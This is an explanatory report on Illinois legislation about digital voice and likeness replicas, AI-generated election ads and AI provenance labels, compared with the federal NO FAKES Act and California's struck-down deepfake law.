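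Creative works that are not about the person whose voice or likeness they use have the least protection. A musician who uses a singer's cloned voice because she likes how it sounds is not parodying or criticizing the singer, and she can no longer use the old exemption for musical works. She would have to argue in court that the First Amendment protects her song.

A platform may remove even a clear parody after a complaint, because removing the clip quickly preserves the company's legal protection and it has little reason to spend time deciding whether an exception applies. The Illinois act adopts the federal copyright procedure for replicas, which lets users contest a removal, but a joke about that week's news will have lost much of its value by the time the clip is restored.

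### House Bill 4762 and contract clauses

House Bill 4875 does not help a performer who has signed away the right to her voice. Edly-Allen filed Senate Bill 3705, the Digital Voice and Likeness Protection Act, on February 9, 2024, to address that problem. Gong-Gershowitz had filed the same text four days earlier as House Bill 4762, which became law.

It makes a contract clause unenforceable if three conditions are all true:

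- The clause allows a digital replica to do work that the person would otherwise have done in person.
- The clause does not give a reasonably specific description of how the other party intends to use the replica.
- The person had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights nor a union whose collective agreement covers replicas.

The bill was stricter as introduced. The Illinois General Assembly's *Digital Voice and Likeness Protection Act* (2024) required the contract to "clearly define and detail all of the proposed uses," which few contracts could do for a new technology. It also applied to existing contracts and required companies to tell people in writing by January 1, 2025, that their clauses were void. The House limited the act to new agreements and removed the notice requirement. Edly-Allen's Senate amendment then introduced the "reasonably specific" standard, according to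 BillSponsor's *Illinois House Bill 4762* (2024).

The act covers contracts for any "personal or professional services," not just performances, which helps explain the range of unions that supported it. SAG-AFTRA, which represents actors, broadcasters and recording artists, filed slips in favor, as did the state AFL-CIO, a roofers' union and a nurses' union. FastDemocracy's *DIGITAL LIKENESS PROTECTION* (2024) lists the Motion Picture Association as an opponent at House hearings in March but not in the Senate, where TechNet took no position. Edly-Allen told the Senate on May 15 that there was no opposition, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Senate Transcript* (2024). The House passed the bill 108 to 0, the Senate passed it 55 to 0, and the House accepted the Senate's changes 115 to 0. Pritzker signed it on August 9, 2024, and it took effect that day as Public Act 103-0830.

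The act does not require artists to have a lawyer or union support when they negotiate over AI replicas, although the Illinois Senate Democrats (2025) later wrote that it does. A performer with neither can still sign a binding clause if it describes the intended uses specifically enough, because then only two of the three conditions are true. The act also sets no minimum pay for a replica.

### A voice actor's contract

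Suppose a narrator without a lawyer or a union records one mystery novel for an audiobook publisher. Her contract allows the publisher to make a digital replica of her voice and use it in any work, for any purpose, forever. The publisher then uses the replica to narrate the sequel.

The clause meets all three conditions. Without the replica, the publisher would have needed her or another narrator to record the sequel. "Any purpose" does not describe a specific use, and nobody represented her. She can therefore treat the clause as void for the sequel. She might also sue under House Bill 4875 if the publisher releases the recording, because a void clause arguably gives no consent. The publisher would reply that it believed the clause was valid and so had no actual knowledge that the replica was unauthorized.

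The result would change if the clause named the sequel and the format, because the description would then be specific. It would also change if her lawyer had negotiated the replica rights, even if the clause still allowed any use. The act relies on a lawyer or union to judge whether a broad license is worth the price.

### House Bill 3178

Edly-Allen and Gong-Gershowitz narrowed the contract law the next year with House Bill 3178. Edly-Allen said in the Senate Democrats' 2025 announcement that SAG-AFTRA and the Motion Picture Association had approved the language. Much of the wording matches a 2024 California law on the same subject, and Gong-Gershowitz said the bill would align the Illinois act with newer standards in other states.

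The bill made three changes, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *HB3178* (2025) and Plural Policy's *Digital Protect-Use Of Replica* (2025). A clause is now unenforceable only as it applies to a new performance by a replica recorded on or after January 1, 2026. A missing description no longer voids the clause if the use is consistent with the contract and with the "fundamental character" of the original recording. The rest of the contract remains in force.

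For the audiobook narrator, the second change matters most. If the publisher used the replica to fix a mispronounced name in the novel she recorded, the clause would probably be valid even if it didn't describe that use. Using the replica to read the sequel would still be a new performance. Cases between these two, such as a replica reading the same novel in Spanish, are harder to decide, and the act does not define "fundamental character."

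The change mainly benefits studios and publishers, which can now make routine edits without listing each one in advance. SAG-AFTRA gave up little for its own members, since the act already doesn't apply to contracts under a union agreement that covers replicas. The House passed the bill 114 to 0 on April 9, 2025, and the Senate passed it 58 to 0 on May 22. Pritzker signed it on August 15, and it took effect as Public Act 104-0282 on January 1, 2026.

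### The NO FAKES Act

Congress is considering a national version of these rights. The NO FAKES Act, sponsored by Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, would give every individual an intellectual property right in their voice and visual likeness. In the last known action on the bill, the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by voice vote on June 18, 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

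The federal bill is tougher than the Illinois act. It would ban products and services designed mainly to create unauthorized replicas, which the Illinois legislature decided not to do. Platforms that make no good-faith effort to remove replicas could owe up to $750,000 for each replica. The bill would also make platforms easier to sue, because Section 230's exception for intellectual property clearly covers federal rights but may not cover state ones.

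The free speech objections are much the same as in Illinois. The bill exempts parody, news and documentaries and lets users contest removals, but senators including the Republican Mike Lee and the Democrat Alex Padilla said it needed more work. NetChoice, a technology trade group, argued that the penalties would push platforms to remove lawful material. TikTok and YouTube support the bill, as does SAG-AFTRA, which published an open letter with more than 16,000 signatures.

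The federal bill would probably not override House Bill 4875. The version introduced in April 2025 would have replaced state claims over digital replicas in expressive works, but it exempted claims under state laws that existed on January 2, 2025, the day after House Bill 4875 took effect. NetChoice complained that the 2026 bill "fails to deliver the uniform national standard its sponsors promised", which suggests that the bill would still allow some state laws. It would probably also leave the contract law in place, because that law governs what a performer can sign away rather than who can sue over a published replica.

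In June 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was negotiating with the White House over a bill that would combine the NO FAKES Act with limits on some state AI laws. The bill's effect on Illinois would depend on which subjects those limits covered.

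## Bills on general deepfakes, election advertising and AI labels, 2024 to 2026

On January 17, 2024, Edly-Allen filed Senate Bill 2786 to bring back the broad right to sue that she had cut from House Bill 2123 the year before. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 2786* (2024), a person could sue over any harmful digital forgery, sexual or not, on nearly the same terms as in the original House bill. SB 2786 also kept the exception for clearly labeled, nonsexual fakes.

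Under this bill, a restaurant owner could have sued a competitor who posted a fake video of the owner spitting in a customer's food, unless the competitor had clearly marked the video as AI-generated.

The Assignments Committee never sent the bill to another committee, no other senator joined as a sponsor, and it lapsed on January 7, 2025. By then House Bill 4875, the law on digital replicas, had taken effect and closed part of the gap. The restaurant owner can use it to sue a competitor who knew the video contained an unauthorized replica of her. But a candidate cannot use it against an opponent's fake ad, because the law exempts political campaigns.

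### Senate Bills 150 and 2996

Edly-Allen's election bill grew out of proposals by Steve Stadelman, a Democratic senator from Rockford. He first proposed labels for AI-generated political ads in 2024, in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB2762*, and again in January 2025, in Senate Bill 150. Edly-Allen became a chief co-sponsor of the second bill on March 27, 2025, a month after Republican Sally Turner did. The bill went back to the Assignments Committee on April 11, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0150* (2025).

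On January 29, 2026, Edly-Allen filed Senate Bill 2996, which copied almost all of Stadelman's text. Both bills applied to a "qualified political advertisement." The Illinois General Assembly's *SB2996* (2026) defines this as any paid ad about a candidate, an election or a ballot question in Illinois that contains an image, audio or video generated "in whole or substantially" with AI. Whoever created the ad, or first published or distributed it, had to include a statement that AI had generated it.

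The statement's form depends on the ad:

- On a graphic, it must be at least as large as most of the other text.
- In an audio ad, a voice must read it at the beginning or end for at least three seconds.
- A video with sound needs the spoken statement and also a written one that stays on screen for at least four seconds.

The State Board of Elections could fine a violator up to $250 for a first violation and up to $1,000 for each later one. Under Senate Bill 2996, but not Stadelman's bill, a candidate who appeared in an opponent's unlabeled ad could also ask a court to stop its publication and, if she won, recover her legal fees.

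Both bills exempted satire and parody, news coverage that identified the material as fake, and stations paid to run an ad. Federal law forbids broadcasters to censor candidates' own ads, so a station could not reject one for lacking a label. Websites and newspapers were exempt if they told advertisers in writing that AI-generated ads needed the statement. The bills also exempted any business regulated by the Federal Communications Commission, and its affiliates, without limiting the exemption to particular activities.

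Edly-Allen narrowed her bill on March 5. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 2996* (2026), an ad would need the statement only if, without it, the ad "may reasonably lead to voter interference, coercion, or intimidation." The duty would apply from 120 days before an election until 60 days after it. The amendment also extended the broadcasters' exemptions to streaming services and apps, but a company paid to run an ad would lose its protection if it intentionally removed the label. News programs would only have to say that the material's authenticity was in question, which is easier for a newsroom that cannot yet prove a clip is fake.

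### A cloned voice and a brightened photograph

Both versions of Senate Bill 2996 would cover a paid online audio ad, run a week before an election, in which a clone of the governor's voice tells people to stay home. The ad would qualify because the voice is AI-generated and the message could keep people from voting. But the bill would do little to stop it, because a group willing to trick people out of voting is unlikely to add a label, and the first fine is at most $250. If the governor is not a candidate, he cannot ask for the court order. Prosecutors would do better with the existing Illinois law against using deception to prevent someone from voting.

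In another ad, a campaign uses AI to brighten the colors in a real photograph of its candidate. The original bill probably did not cover this, because the software improved the picture rather than generating it. But the bill did not define "substantially," so a cautious campaign might have added the label anyway. The amendment removes the doubt, since brighter colors do not interfere with anyone's vote.

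A realistic fake video of a candidate admitting to taking bribes is a harder case. The original bill clearly required a label on such a video. Under the amendment, the opponent who paid for the ad could argue that it persuades voters with a lie but does not interfere with, coerce or intimidate them. A court might reject that argument, because the amendment still lets candidates sue over ads that feature them, and that right would be of little use if the definition excluded attack ads. But the amendment does not define "voter interference," so the video might not need a label.

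### The ACLU's objection

Stephen Ragan of the ACLU testified against Senate Bill 150 in committee. He argued that voters would distrust harmless material if it carried an AI label, according to The Center Square, a news service. His examples were a brightened photograph and a candidate who uses AI to rephrase an old message or to find patterns in an opponent's voting record. The examples of rephrasing and finding patterns were weaker, because the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0150* (2025) covered only images, audio and video.

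Ragan also said it was unclear how anyone would establish that an ad was AI-generated, and that the bill's definition of AI did not match those in other Illinois laws. He said each airing would count as a separate violation, and warned that "the specter of large fines" would discourage political speech. On his reading, a campaign that ran one unlabeled ad 100 times could owe up to $99,250. The bill's text is ambiguous. It makes "each qualified political advertisement" that someone distributes or airs a separate violation, which could also mean one violation per ad, regardless of how often it runs.

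Sue Rezin, a Republican senator, asked Stadelman where the bill drew the line between touching up a picture and deception. He replied that the bill was not aimed at superficial changes and that he was open to better wording. TechNet, a technology trade group, took no position. Its Midwest director, Tyler Diers, agreed that creators of deceptive political media should disclose it, but suggested waiting for the results of lawsuits in Minnesota and California.

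Senate Bill 2996 as filed met none of Ragan's objections. The March amendment meets two by limiting the label to ads that could affect voting and adopting the definition of AI in the Illinois Human Rights Act. That definition also suits the subject better because it mentions systems that generate content, while the old one mentioned only predictions, recommendations and decisions. The fines are unchanged, and the bill still gives the Board of Elections no method for identifying AI-generated ads. The candidate's right to a court order adds a free speech problem, because a judge could stop a political ad in the last days of a campaign.

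Stadelman joined Edly-Allen's bill on March 10, and the amendment went to the Executive Committee's elections subcommittee the next day. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB2996* (2026) records no vote to adopt the amendment. The last known entry, dated April 24 in PRIA's *ELEC CD-AI ADVERT DISCLOSURE* (2026), extended the bill's deadline to May 15.

### *Kohls v. Bonta* and the laws of other states

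The best-known court case on election deepfakes concerned a stricter California law from September 2024. The law banned maliciously distributing deceptive AI-made election material, starting 120 days before an election, and let anyone who received it sue. Parody was legal only if labeled. Christopher Kohls, who had cloned Kamala Harris's voice for a mock campaign ad, sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

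In *Kohls v. Bonta*, federal judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025. He held that it regulated speech because of its content and so had to pass the strictest constitutional test. He found that it failed because it restricted humor and criticism as well as harmful lies, and because the state could rely on other speakers to rebut a fake. He also found the required parody label too burdensome, because letters of the required size would have filled the screen in Kohls's video. In the 2024 ruling, Mendez left in place a rule requiring a spoken disclosure in altered audio recordings. He also rejected a companion law that required large platforms to remove election deepfakes, because Section 230 overrode it.

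Minnesota's criminal ban has lasted longer. A federal judge refused to block it in January 2025, but on procedural grounds, so the ruling gives little support to similar laws.

Twenty-nine states had laws on election deepfakes in effect in June 2026, according to National Conference of State Legislatures figures cited in *As states ban political deepfakes, Mass. lawmakers lag behind* (Curi and Deehan, 2026). Courts had struck down two other laws, in California and Hawaii, on First Amendment grounds. Minnesota and Texas ban political deepfakes for a set period before an election, and Maryland bans them all year. The rest require disclosure, as Senate Bill 2996 would.

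Edly-Allen's bill would be easier to defend than California's law. It doesn't ban any message, applies only to paid ads and exempts parody without requiring a label. But a campaign could argue that a three-second spoken statement is too long, since it takes up a fifth of a 15-second ad and half of a six-second one. Defenders of the amended bill would also have to explain how it serves voters if it leaves out fake confessions and similar attack ads.

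### Senate Bills 1929 and 3263

The election bills rely on advertisers to label their own ads. Edly-Allen's two bills on provenance data would instead require technology companies to attach information about a file's origin automatically.

She filed the first, Senate Bill 1929, on February 6, 2025. The Illinois General Assembly's *Provenance Data Requirements Act* (2025) required companies with public AI generators to attach provenance data to images, video and audio made entirely by AI. For real material that a user had significantly changed with AI, the companies only had to offer a tool for adding the data, so someone who swapped a face in a real video could leave the data out. Platforms with at least a million monthly users had to keep the data and show users that it existed. Camera and phone makers had to let people turn on provenance data for their own recordings. The bill contained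 no penalties.

No other senator signed on to the bill, and it went back to the Assignments Committee on April 11, 2025 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB1929*, 2025). Representative Sue Scherer filed a House bill with the same synopsis in January 2026, but it stalled in March (Illinois General Assembly, *HB4711*, 2026).

Senate Bill 3263, the *Artificial Intelligence Provenance Data Act*, which Edly-Allen filed on February 3, 2026, is longer and tougher. Much of its wording matches California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 and a 2025 law that extended that act to platforms and cameras. The bill would require AI providers with more than a million monthly users worldwide to put a machine-readable label in every image, video or audio clip their AI creates. Where technically feasible, the label would have to give the provider's name, the AI's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier,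 and be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove."

Each provider would also have to offer a free tool for reading its labels. Anyone could upload a file or paste a link to check whether that provider's AI had created or altered the content. The provider could not collect personal information from the tool's users, except contact details they chose to leave with feedback. The tool would have to accept text too, although the bill does not require labels in text.

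Platforms with more than two million monthly users would have to look for labels that follow widely adopted technical standards, tell users when they find one and let them inspect it. They could not knowingly remove these labels if it was feasible to avoid doing so. New cameras and phones would add a label by default, but users could turn this off.

A provider that licenses its AI to another company would also have to revoke the license within 96 hours of learning that the company has removed the labeling function. Websites could not knowingly offer downloads of AI that does not label its output. This could force sites that host freely available image generators to drop many of them, because users who run a model on their own computers can often switch off its labels.

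AI providers, platforms and device makers that broke the law would owe up to $5,000 per violation. Only the attorney general could sue. Download sites are not listed among those who owe penalties, but the attorney general could seek a court order against them.

### What a label can show

C2PA, a widely used standard developed by a coalition of technology and media companies, attaches a signed record to a file. The software that makes a picture computes a digital fingerprint of it, stores the fingerprint with details such as the maker and the date, and signs this record with a secret key. A reading tool checks the signature and computes the fingerprint again. If someone has changed the picture since the signing, the fingerprints do not match.

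A screenshot creates a new file without the attached record, and many websites discard attached data when they compress an upload. A watermark, a faint pattern in the picture or sound itself, usually survives copying and compression, but heavy editing or a second AI model can erase it. Senate Bill 3263 would probably push AI providers to use both, because an attached record alone is easy to remove. However, platforms would not have to look for a watermark that follows no common standard, so a user might have to try several companies' watermark readers.

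Even an intact label shows only a file's source, not whether its content is true. A real photograph with a false caption has an accurate label, as does a new photograph of a screen showing a fake. A missing label proves nothing, because the file may be old, may have lost its label or may come from software that never added one.

A label in the ad with the governor's cloned voice could give the Board of Elections the evidence of AI use that Ragan said was missing, but only if the group had used a provider covered by the law and had not removed the label. The campaign's brightened photograph might get a label too, because the bill's labels also identify AI that "altered" content. That would raise Ragan's worry about harmless edits again, though the label would be in the file rather than across the ad.

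### The end of the 104th General Assembly

Senate Bill 3263 attracted more support than Edly-Allen's earlier labeling bill. Seven Democratic senators joined her in April 2026: Rachel Ventura (chief co-sponsor), Robert Martwick, Graciela Guzmán, Karina Villa, Mark Walker, Adriane Johnson and Mike Porfirio. The Senate extended its deadline three times, but the bill never left the subcommittee on AI and social media for a vote. It went back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3263* (2026).

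In her announcements from mid-May to August in the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Caucus News* (2026), Edly-Allen celebrates her new law on the safety of advanced AI models but mentions neither this bill nor Senate Bill 2996. Neither bill is known to have moved in the autumn session. The 104th General Assembly ends on January 13, 2027, when the legislators elected in November 2026 take office. Her two labeling bills and the two election bills will lapse unless both chambers pass them by then.
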